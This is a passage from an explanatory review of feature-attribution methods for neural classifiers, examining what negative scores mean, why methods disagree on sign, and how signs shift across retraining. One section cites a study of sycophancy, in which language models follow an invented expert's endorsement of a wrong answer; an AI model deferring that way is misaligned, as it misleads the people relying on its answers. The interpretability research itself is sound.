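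Keeping the tenth of pixels with the highest IG scores gave higher accuracy than keeping the lowest tenth on all three datasets, which supports the view that IG's positive scores mark the more useful pixels. The same leakage could inflate these figures, because the choice of pixels to keep also depends on the class. As a stricter check, Cai and colleagues froze the original network and retrained only its classification head. Keeping IG's top tenth then gave accuracies of 96.5% on MNIST, 31.6% on CIFAR10 and 36.3% on STL10, compared with 32.9%, 19.1% and 15.3% for a random tenth.

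They also removed the pixels with the largest absolute scores, whether positive or negative. With only the head retrained, accuracy on MNIST fell to 11.35%, which is what a model gets by always answering "1". This is consistent with the large negative scores having marked useful pixels, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 97%, which came from retraining the whole network. For the photographs, the effect was small or absent. Accuracy on STL10 was 13.2%, compared with 15.3% after random removal, and accuracy on CIFAR10 was 19.7%, compared with 19.1%.

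### When integrated gradients failed on a transformer

Cai and colleagues ran the head-only tests on two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, Swin, is a transformer. On Swin, IG did about as badly as random scores, both when they kept the highest-scoring pixels and when they removed the pixels with the largest absolute scores. Gradient times input performed similarly.

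They suggest two causes. The output may stay flat along most of the path from baseline to input, so that the average slope contains little information. Or the contributions of interacting features may cancel, as in

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Along the straight path, the two values are always equal, so both slopes are zero throughout and both features score 0. Yet setting either feature back to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

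A small change to the input also produces misleading signs. At (1, 0.9) the output is 0.01, and IG gives the features scores of +0.10 and −0.09. Setting the first feature to 0 would raise the output to 0.81, even though its score is positive, and setting the second to 0 would raise it to 1.

Cai and colleagues propose averaging over several paths. A version of IG that adds noise to the points on the path did recover on Swin, but solving their example can't be the reason. In that example, the noise is as likely to raise a slope as to lower it, so both features would still score 0 on average. Completeness also requires the two scores to sum to 0 there, so any method that satisfies completeness and treats the features alike must score both 0.

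All of these models classify images. A text has dozens or hundreds of tokens, while an image has many thousands of pixels, and removing 90% of a short review would leave only a few words. IG's failure on Swin is a reason to check it on text transformers, but not evidence that it fails there.

### Deleting words from text

A more direct test is to delete the negatively scored tokens and see whether the model becomes more confident. The nearest evidence from transformer text classifiers comes from deleting the positively scored ones. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* trained RoBERTa on texts with random numbers of masked tokens so that the model could handle gaps. The paper then masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps, recomputing the scores each time, and compared the fall in performance with the fall under random masking. Some runs ranked tokens by signed score, others by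 absolute value. The table gives the area between the two performance curves for SST-2 film reviews, in percent. A higher number means that masking by score reduced performance more, relative to random masking.

| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| IG | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

For removal and IG, the signs are clearly informative. Masking only the words that support a label leaves the words that count against it, and the paper notes that this can make the model predict the opposite label, as we would expect if many of the remaining words were opposing rather than irrelevant. For gradient times input, masking words by signed score did less damage than masking at random, while masking by absolute value did more, so the magnitudes were useful but the signs were misleading.

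Removal has an advantage in this test because its scores are themselves the effects of masking one token. The test also evaluates the whole ranking, so it doesn't measure how often an individual negative score is correct.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) deleted the most negative token and measured how much the list of training examples with the most influence on the prediction changed, rather than the change in the model's confidence. Deleting the most positive token changed the list most in sentiment analysis, but deleting the most negative token changed it most in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The most negative token in that task is therefore very unlikely to be irrelevant, but the result doesn't show in which direction it pushed the prediction.

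Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested signs directly. For each input, they removed the token with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the sign implied. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token. These are the shares of inputs with the wrong sign:

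| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention weight times size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention weight times sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Attention weights are always positive, so the first row means that removing the top-ranked word of a Yelp review raised the model's confidence almost a third of the time. Multiplying by the gradient nearly eliminates these errors, and both the size and the sign of the gradient contribute. IG's error rate varied from 4% in one model to 23% in another.

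The text models in this study were older networks with an attention layer, and the only transformers answered questions about pictures. Errors also became more common with more layers, so the low error rates for text may not apply to a model like BERT. The test covers one token per input and pools positive and negative scores. A method could therefore pass mainly because its largest scores are positive and correct.

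### Which words get a minus

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) examined negative scores in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They applied IG to five 8-billion-parameter language models as they answered multiple-choice questions after an invented expert had endorsed a wrong answer. The target was the logit of the model's chosen answer. About half of the 2.44 million token scores were negative, and the largest negative scores fell overwhelmingly on punctuation and words such as "the", "is" and "of".

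Nguyen and colleagues describe negatively scored tokens as resisting the prediction, but they didn't delete any to check. Half of the scores would also be negative if most signs were noise around zero. Their measure of the expert's influence differed significantly between models that followed the expert and models that resisted in 57 of 75 configurations when it excluded negative scores, but in only 31 when it included them. They note that the version with negative scores divides by a total that can come close to zero, so its poor performance doesn't show that the negative scores were uninformative.

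Small words can still have a real effect. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) examined a BERT film-review classifier with a method that gives each token an importance and a separate signed value. Words with high importance and strongly negative values included "anyway", "somehow", "maybe" and "however". A negative value here means that the word pushes the classifier towards the negative-review class, whichever class it predicts.

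*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) gives an example from a negative review in which the word "bit" softens the criticism. "Bit" received a negative score for the predicted class, "negative", when the method compared it with other words that could have stood there, such as "very". Replacing it with a zero vector didn't produce a negative score. So "bit" opposes the class compared with a stronger word, but not necessarily compared with no word at all.

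### Deleting negative evidence from pictures

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, carried out the missing deletion test on an image classifier, VGG19. They scored each patch of a picture by

$$\phi_i = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

where the denominator is the average probability of class *y* when a generative model fills in the patch. As they removed more of the negatively scored patches, the average probability of the predicted class rose.

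A negative score means that removing that patch alone raises the probability, so this result follows partly from how the score is defined. The test also shows that the probability still rises when many such patches are removed together, which isn't guaranteed. In "superb flawless", for example, deleting either word alone raised the logit, but deleting both lowered it.

Yi and colleagues also compared scores for different classes on the same picture. VGG19 misclassified an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The horns scored negative for "ox" and positive for "hartebeest", because all hartebeests in the training pictures have horns but some oxen don't. Horns would be useful for recognising many oxen, but here they fit "hartebeest" better, which scores for "ox" alone wouldn't have shown. In another picture, a snow leopard's face scored positive for both "snow leopard" and "tiger".

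### Relevant sounds and correct answers

Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared the signs of attribution scores with the correct answers in five language models that take audio as input. They assembled ten-second scenes from separate recordings so that they knew when each sound occurred. They then asked the models yes-or-no questions about which sounds were present, in what order and how often. To estimate Shapley values, they silenced half-second windows in random orders and measured how the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits (yes minus no) changed. The table shows the share of attribution on the relevant sounds that was positive, minus the share that was negative.

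| Question | Correct answer | Model answered correctly | Model answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sound present? | Yes | +0.420 | +0.098 |
| Order of sounds | Yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| Order of sounds | No | −0.051 | +0.112 |

When the models correctly answered "no" to a question about order, the relevant sounds had a negative net score. The scores were for "yes", so a negative score supported "no" and was a sign that the models had used the evidence correctly. When the models wrongly answered "yes", the same kind of sound had a positive net score. Part of this reversal follows from completeness, because a model that answers "yes" has a higher output, so its scores tend to have a higher total.

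By contrast, when the models wrongly answered "no" to whether a sound was present, the sound itself still pushed towards "yes", so something else must have outweighed it. Overall, attribution was concentrated on the relevant sound in 67% to 73% of each model's wrong answers, which suggests that the models often detected the sound but misinterpreted it or failed to use it.

Morais and colleagues also report that on 24% to 39% of questions, depending on the model, attribution was concentrated on the relevant sound but its main sign favoured the wrong answer. These figures are hard to interpret because a plus always supports the model's own answer according to the main text, but always supports "yes" according to the appendix. The net scores above fit the appendix's definition, but the percentages may follow the main text's.

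The signs were hard to interpret for counting questions. The net score was slightly positive (+0.019) when the correct answer was "no", and Morais and colleagues point out that a count depends on all the sounds together. Because they used only about five random orders per clip, they draw conclusions from averages over thousands of questions rather than from single scores.

### What each experiment can tell apart

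| Experiment | Relevant or irrelevant? | Opposing or supporting? | Used for several classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Retraining on leftover pixels | Partly, because the removal can leak the label | No | Suggested by examples, not measured |
| Masking text by signed score | Partly, for groups of tokens | Partly, for groups of tokens | No |
| Removing the top-scoring token | Partly | Yes, for that token | No |
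| Deleting negative patches and comparing classes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in single examples |
| TRACE | Yes, since the relevant sounds are known | Yes, on average | No, since there are only two answers |

In a text classifier, one could distinguish all three cases by deleting a single negatively scored token and recording every class's logit. If deleting "software" lowers the business and technology logits, leaves the sport logit unchanged, and raises the probability of business, then the word supports both business and technology, but it supports technology more and so lowers the probability of business. Deleting an ignored word would leave all three logits unchanged, and deleting a word that opposed only business would raise only the business logit.

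## How often methods disagree on sign, and why

Two attribution methods can give the same token opposite signs for the same prediction. It is hard to tell from published studies how often this happens, because most of them measure whether methods pick the same tokens, and either ignore the signs or combine token agreement and sign agreement in one number.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measures come from Krishna and colleagues. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features, so the measures compare short lists. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the *k* tokens with the largest scores, regardless of sign, in explanations *A* and *B*. Then

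$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_A \cap T_B : \mathrm{sign}\,\phi_i^A = \mathrm{sign}\,\phi_i^B\}|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement counts a token only if both explanations list it with the same sign and at the same rank. Rank agreement is the same except that it ignores the sign.

Krishna and colleagues' text experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used an LSTM, a network that reads one word after another and that transformers have largely replaced. The model sorted AG News stories into four topics. The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They compared the methods' top 11 words, a quarter of the average text length, on 7,600 stories. For most pairs of methods, signed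 rank agreement was below 0.1.

Rank agreement, which doesn't depend on signs, was also below 0.1 for most pairs. The signed figure would therefore have been just as low even if the methods had never given a word opposite signs, although people often cite such figures as evidence that methods contradict each other.

### How practitioners chose between explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a network that predicts COMPAS scores, which US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the appendix, they compared each pair of methods on the defendant for whom the two methods' rankings matched best. Participants still judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed.

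When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the comparisons that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because someone who always picks the more intuitive explanation will rarely notice unexpected model behavior.

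Fourteen participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's figure of 86% for those who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do is therefore 12 of these 14 people.

### Separating signs from the choice of words

Sign agreement has a flaw that follows from its definition: it can't exceed feature agreement. Two explanations that list different words get a low score even if they never contradict each other. Here are three invented explanations of one review, each showing its top four words:

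| Word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| dull | −0.6 | | −0.6 |
| plot | +0.4 | | +0.4 |
| but | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| slow | | −0.4 | |
| cast | | +0.2 | |

A and B share two words and give both the same sign, so their sign agreement is 2/4 = 0.5. A and C share all four words but give opposite signs to "great" and "but", so their sign agreement is also 0.5. Signed rank agreement is even more misleading. It is 0.25 for A and B, because only "great" has the same position in both lists, and 0.5 for A and C.

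Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement removes the problem. The result is the percentage of shared words whose signs match, which is 100% for A and B and 50% for A and C.

Krishna and colleagues report feature agreement of 0.9535 and sign agreement of 0.9218 between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs, where the methods scored whole regions of each picture. The two methods therefore gave the same sign to about 97% of the regions they both listed. Dividing signed rank agreement by rank agreement, 0.8193 by 0.8478, also gives 97%. For text, they present sign agreement as a heatmap and don't discuss its values, so this ratio can't be calculated from the numbers they report.

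The ratio covers only tokens that both methods score as important. Signs are probably less stable for tokens with small scores, so the ratio likely overstates agreement across a whole text.

### What chance would produce

An agreement figure is hard to judge without a random baseline. With *n* words in the text, two random lists of *k* words have an expected feature agreement of *k*/*n*. If the signs are also random, the expected sign agreement is *k*/(2*n*). A given position holds the same word in both lists with probability 1/*n*, so the expected signed rank agreement is 1/(2*n*).

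For 11 words out of 44, the values expected by chance are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.011. A signed rank agreement of 0.1 would therefore be almost nine times the chance level of 0.011, although it looks low on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61 on the news stories, well above the chance level of 0.25.

Chance also complicates comparisons between datasets. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, for which random lists would have a feature agreement of 0.71. They found more disagreement for text than for tables, and suggest on that basis that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Some of that difference would appear even if the methods were equally consistent on both.

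For the ratio, the chance level is 50% only if plus and minus are equally common. If a share *p* of the listed tokens is positive in both explanations, independent signs match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 68% when *p* is 0.8. For the photographs, chance alone would produce 97% only if about 98.5% of the listed regions were positive. Without knowing that share, one can't tell how much of the 97% reflects real agreement about direction.

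### What studies of transformers measured

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They used five datasets, 500 texts from each and three training runs per model. Their measure was Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. These are the averages for short film reviews from SST-2:

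| Methods compared | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| IG and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and IG | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.87 means that two methods order about 93% of token pairs the same way. A τ of 0.05 means they agree on about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to estimate SHAP values, but their token rankings on DistilBERT were almost unrelated.

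The main text doesn't specify whether a large negative score ranks at the top or the bottom. Neither ranking would measure agreement on sign. If the ranking uses absolute values, reversing every sign leaves τ at 1. If it uses signed scores, subtracting the same amount from every score can make positive scores negative without changing the order.

Low correlations can also hide similarities that matter to a reader. In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average correlation between methods was 0.01. This happens because τ gives pairs of unimportant tokens as much weight as pairs that include the most important one.

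In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) examined how the length of the list affects agreement. They trained DistilBERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed best, while every pair that included IG or gradient times input was in the group with the lowest agreement. The gradient-based methods had agreed better with one another on Krishna and colleagues' LSTM.

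For two methods, the measure in this study equals *k* divided by the number of tokens that at least one of them lists. Two lists of four with nothing in common contain eight tokens and get 4/8 = 0.5, the worst possible score. Kamp and colleagues also tried choosing *k* separately for each explanation by counting the local peaks in its scores, which gave an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for IG. This made IG and gradient times input agree more with other methods than short fixed lists did. The lists contain the tokens with the highest scores rather than the largest absolute ones, so a strongly negative token comes last.

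In a follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found that the methods prefer different kinds of words. About 10% of the top four tokens from IG and gradient times input were punctuation. Methods agreed more when compared by phrase instead of by token. In one example, 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one method's top four, but most methods picked some part of "are standing" and some part of "are unloading".

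This study doesn't compare signs either, and it notes that earlier ways of choosing *k* automatically don't explicitly handle negative scores. It cites a study of software defect prediction by Roy and colleagues (2022), in which methods disagreed most about which features ranked highest, less about their order and least about their signs. That fits the 97% figure for photographs, but neither result comes from a text transformer.

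Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared five attribution methods on a transformer that sorts medical abstracts into five categories, but did not measure sign agreement. They chose the methods partly because each distinguishes positive from negative contributions, but they compared the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores and used the signs only for display. Two explanations that differed only in sign would therefore count as identical. By this measure, the methods agreed more on clear-cut categories than on a vague one for general conditions.

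*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports that integrated gradients correlates moderately with SHAP, but it uses absolute scores, so the correlation doesn't measure agreement on sign. Its features are also patterns inside a network rather than tokens.

You et al. kept the signs when they compared IG and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with removal effects in BERT, but then rescaled the scores in a way that could have reversed some signs. Even without the rescaling, their correlation wouldn't measure sign agreement. The scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly with −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, though every pair has opposite signs.

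None of these studies reports how often two methods give opposite signs to the same token in a transformer's input. Liu and colleagues' violation test comes closest, but the text classifiers they tested were not transformers.

### Different targets and baselines

The simplest reason for opposite signs is that two methods explain different outputs. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used a classifier that decides whether an abstract supports a category's description, contradicts it or does neither. They computed removal scores from the probability of "supports" but gradient times input from its logit. A word can raise the logit but lower the probability, as "software" does in the takeover report. Removal then gives the word a minus and gradient times input may give it a plus, without either method being wrong.

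The comparison also mixes baselines. Removal replaces each word with a mask token, while gradient times input in effect extends the slope back to a vector of zeros. The two methods can give a word opposite signs if it is more favourable than one baseline but less favourable than the other.

Researchers can rule out both causes by giving every method the same target and baseline. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for every method that needed one, so different baselines don't explain why IG and DeepLIFT agreed on the LSTM but not on DistilBERT.

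### Opposite signs with the same target and baseline

Matching the target and baseline isn't always enough. Consider the function

$$f(a,b) = ab^2 - 0.4a$$

with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 0.6. IG moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together, so at a fraction α of the way the slope for *a* is α² − 0.4. Its average gives

$$\phi_a^{\text{IG}} = \int_0^1 (\alpha^2 - 0.4)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

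The Shapley value needs only the outputs with each input fully on or off. Adding *a* first changes the output from 0 to −0.4. Adding it after *b* changes the output from 0 to 0.6. The average is

$$\phi_a^{\text{Shapley}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.4 + 0.6) = +0.10$$

| Method | *a* | *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.07 | +0.67 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | +0.10 | +0.50 | 0.6 |
| Removal | +0.60 | +1.00 | 1.6 |
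| Gradient times input | +0.60 | +2.00 | 2.6 |

IG and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, and both results are exact. They differ only in how they divide the term *ab*². The Shapley value gives each input half, while IG gives *a* one third and *b* two thirds because *b* appears twice in the product. Both assign the full −0.4 to *a* for its separate effect. More generally, if that effect is −*c*, the two methods give *a* opposite signs whenever *c* is between 1/3 and 1/2.

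IG's negative score for *a* comes entirely from inputs that are only partly present, as it did in one version of "superb flawless". Setting *a* to 0 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, so the negative score doesn't mean that *a* holds the output down, even though −0.07 is the correct average for the path.

### Sampling noise

Most software estimates Shapley values and LIME scores from a sample of altered texts, and a small sample can give the wrong sign. In the example above, each random order contributes either −0.4 or +0.6 to the estimate for *a*. With five orders, the estimate is negative 19% of the time and exactly zero 31% of the time. With 100 orders, it is negative about 2% of the time. Sampling is unnecessary with only two inputs, but a text of 44 words has about 18 trillion subsets, too many to test. Krishna and colleagues used 500 altered texts for each explanation. They had checked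 that more samples made little difference to the scores overall, but the signs of individual small scores could still be wrong.

On the news stories, KernelSHAP typically had rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the other methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. Noise may be one reason KernelSHAP agreed less. On photographs, where the number of regions was probably much smaller, KernelSHAP and LIME had a correlation of 0.90.

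Noise could also explain much of the gap between IG and Grad-SHAP in Neely and colleagues' results. Grad-SHAP estimates the same kind of path average as IG, but from randomly chosen points. With a single baseline, it should approach IG as the number of points grows, yet the correlation between the two on DistilBERT was only 0.50. DistilBERT's slopes may vary more along the path than the LSTM's, in which case its average would need more points.

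Rerunning the method with different random samples shows whether noise is causing the disagreement. If a token's sign changes between runs on the same model, the sign isn't reliable enough to compare with another method's.

### When propagation rules break down

DeepLIFT's original rules don't cover attention, which is a likely reason for the collapse on DistilBERT. LIME offers a partial check because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. On SST-2, LIME's correlation with DeepLIFT fell from 0.47 on the LSTM to 0.06 on DistilBERT, while its correlation with IG fell less, from 0.50 to 0.29. But on the longer IMDB reviews, LIME's correlation with IG fell from 0.65 to 0.11, so DeepLIFT's rules can't be the whole explanation.

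You and colleagues isolated the effect of a single rule. They started with AttnLRP and switched some layers to Ali and colleagues' rule, which holds the attention weights fixed. The model, the target and the removal effects used for comparison stayed the same. These are the correlations with removal effects on SST reviews:

| Layers with fixed attention weights | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
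| First 6 of 12 | 0.29 |
| Last 3 | 0.38 |
| Last 6 | 0.55 |
| All 12 | 0.52 |

Most of the difference comes from the later layers. You et al. suggest two reasons. AttnLRP may credit tokens for the equal shares of attention that a softmax gives by default. Its softmax rule also relies on the slope at the actual input, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token entirely. On IMDB the gain was much smaller, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.30 whichever layers they changed.

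### Different questions or wrong answers

Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing between two conflicting explanations is usually a modelling decision rather than a question of which is correct, because each method follows from its own assumptions. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study declined to choose between two methods for a similar reason, saying that one compares the input with a baseline while the other describes the model's behaviour close to the input.

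The strongest evidence for this view comes from simple models. On the tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and that gradient times input agreed with IG, but that methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The pattern also held for logistic regression, whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. The gradient of the log-odds is the weight $w_i$, and gradient times input is $w_i x_i$, so the two have opposite signs whenever the feature's value is negative, even though nothing in the model is hidden or hard to compute.

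Neely and colleagues add that there may be no single ideal ranking of tokens. If two words together reveal a contradiction between sentences, it isn't clear which should rank higher. They conclude that researchers shouldn't judge a method by its agreement with other methods.

The opposing view is that some methods misdescribe the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead different methods to produce "differently false explanations". The preference for punctuation also supports this view. The sentence pairs in Kamp and colleagues' 2024 study normally end in full stops whatever the label, so the classifier could hardly have relied on them.

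Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such faults by training BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of words or punctuation marks with random labels, so neither a token's position nor its identity carried any information about the label. They recorded where the highest-scoring token fell for each of six methods, but did not analyse signs. The plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions, such as the start of the text. Across three datasets and two models, the method that differed most from the others always had the strongest position bias, and in four of the six cases it also had the strongest bias towards particular tokens.

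A majority among six methods is weak evidence that the outlier is wrong, because methods can agree when their calculations overlap, as DeepLIFT's and Deep-SHAP's do. If most methods spread their top tokens evenly, a method that doesn't will automatically be far from the rest, so its uneven spread and its distance from the other methods aren't independent measurements. The gradient may also be measuring sensitivity correctly, since a trained network can be more sensitive to its first token even if that token is useless for predicting the label.

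Deletion tests don't resolve these disagreements either. You et al. removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how much higher BERT's output stayed when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first than when the highest-scoring ones were. On SST, AttnLRP scored 0.83 and removal effects scored 0.78, although their token scores were only weakly correlated. Two methods can therefore disagree about many tokens and do about equally well on the same test. IG scored 0.12 on SST and −0.72 on IMDB, where the output stayed higher when the supposedly most helpful tokens were removed first. That looks like a real failure, unless rescaling the scores reversed their order for some texts.

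Both views are right about some pairs of methods. IG and the Shapley value are each defined using only the model's function, the target and the baseline. If two such scores have opposite signs, one can check each against its own definition, by testing completeness with more steps for IG or by taking more samples for the Shapley value. If both signs stay the same, the methods are measuring different quantities, as they do for *ab*² − 0.4*a*.

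AttnLRP has no such definition, and its scores can depend partly on how the network is implemented. A conflict between AttnLRP and IG may therefore not correspond to anything in the model's behaviour. Finding out what the token does in that text would require changing the token and running the model again.

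## Whether signs survive retraining and further training

If a company retrains its review classifier with a new seed, the new model will usually be about as accurate as the old one, but a word in the same review may get the opposite sign. The two invented "tour de force" classifiers show how this can happen. The word "force" had opposite signs in the two models, but their outputs were the same for every real review. Both would therefore fit the training data equally well, and the seed may determine which one training produces.

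Signs can also change between two checkpoints of a single training run, or between two runs of the attribution method on an unchanged model.

### Noise from the explainer

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separate the effect of retraining from the effect of rerunning SHAP. One seed controls model training, and another selects the background, a random sample of 100 people whose values fill in for missing features. They vary one seed while holding the other fixed, with five runs each time. They use tables of data on loans, incomes and diabetes, and one of their models is a transformer designed for tables.

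In one example, this transformer confidently predicts that an applicant is a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP gives loan amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant gives savings, checking account and credit history.

Retraining with a new seed generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did when the dataset had 392 or 988 people, but redrawing the background had the larger effect with about 45,000 people. Some of that larger effect may come from SHAP's random choice of feature subsets, which Hwang and colleagues note they couldn't fully control.

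Changing the background data changes SHAP's baseline, which can reverse a score's sign even if the SHAP values are computed exactly. In a linear model, for example, a feature's score changes sign when the background average crosses the applicant's value. Suppose an applicant's income is a tenth of a standard deviation above the population average. The average income of 100 random people has a standard error of the same size, so it exceeds the applicant's income about 16% of the time. In those runs, the income score has the opposite sign from the one the population average would give.

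Hwang and colleagues didn't count such reversals. Most of their measures rank features by absolute score. They also computed the distance between two lists of signed scores, but a change from +0.01 to −0.01 adds the same amount to that distance as a change from 0.05 to 0.07.

Replacing the random background with a few cluster averages made the scores much more stable from run to run. On one of the large credit datasets, however, the top three features then often differed from the top three SHAP features computed with all the training data as background. Getting the same sign from repeated explanations therefore doesn't show that the baseline was sensible.

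Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, made a similar comparison on breast-cancer data with 30 features. They called a pair of features unstable if the order of importance within the pair flipped more than 10% of the time. Across 20 neural networks trained with different seeds, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Across 20 runs of KernelSHAP on one network, 11% were unstable, and using 200 background samples instead of 50 reduced this to 4%. The dataset is small, so the result fits Hwang and colleagues' pattern.

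For text, SHAP usually replaces hidden words with one fixed token, so there is no background sample to change between runs. The remaining noise in its scores comes from testing only some subsets of the words. Removal, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) involve no sampling, so any difference in their scores between two models comes from the models themselves.

### Two hundred versions of one classifier

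In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French BERT-style model, 200 times on the same 8,000 articles to distinguish opinion pieces from news reports. The random seed set the classification head's initial weights, the order of the articles and which neurons dropout switched off at each training step. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The 100 most accurate models all scored at least 95.4%, and Bogaert and colleagues judged the differences among them too small to be statistically significant on 1,000 test articles.

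They then explained the models' predictions for two short news texts on which the models agreed. The correlation between the scores of different models was only 0.15 for one and 0.42 for the other. All the models classified a third text correctly, but two of them put most weight on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while another emphasised nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union".

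A simpler classifier, a logistic regression on 19 features of the writing such as the share of adjectives, gave identical explanations each time it was retrained because its training always ends at the same solution, but its accuracy was 88.9%.

None of these figures describes signs, because the scores can't be negative. Bogaert and colleagues used the version of LRP from Chefer and colleagues' *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which sets negative products to zero. A word that opposes the class in one model and supports it in another would score zero in the first and positive in the second, as would a word that the first model ignores and the second uses. Some of the low correlation could come from sign reversals, but the scores can't show whether it does. The logistic regression display has the same limitation, since it sets a feature's contribution to zero if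 its sign doesn't match the prediction.

### When one word decides the class

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, investigated when explanations are stable. They generated 10,000 ten-word sentences that each contain either "John" or "James", and the name determines the class. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these sentences with 200 seeds and kept 100 models, all with perfect accuracy. The explanations were almost identical across models, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

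Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still made no mistakes. The explanations stayed nearly identical for sentences with "John", but the stability measure fell to about 0.7 for sentences without it, where no word is the reason for the label. On average, words at the start and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word received slightly more relevance, which may explain why the measure wasn't close to 0.

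This 0.7 isn't directly comparable with the 0.15 and 0.42 for the French texts. Loncour and colleagues correlate each model's scores with the average over the other models, which is less noisy than a single model's scores. If each model's scores are a shared pattern plus independent variation that is equally large in every model, the correlation with the average of many models is roughly the square root of the correlation between two models. The table uses this rule to fill in figures the studies don't give.

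| Text | Two models compared | One model compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| French text 1 | 0.15 | about 0.39 |
| French text 2 | 0.42 | about 0.65 |
| Sentence without "John" | about 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sentence with "John" | close to 1 | close to 1 |

On this reckoning, explanations of a class marked only by absence are about as unstable as those of the second French text.

The relevance scores come from the same version of LRP, so this study can't detect sign changes either. Signs might be especially unstable across models for sentences without "John". A baseline of mask tokens doesn't contain "John" either, and the classifier may well assign it to the same class as the sentence. By completeness, the scores would then sum to almost zero, and small differences between models could determine each word's sign.

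In real tasks, stability also differed between the two classes of the French articles, and between those articles and a set of scientific abstracts about astrophysics or number theory. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts contain more words that indicate the class, but they note that the texts also differ in length and language.

### Averages and frozen layers

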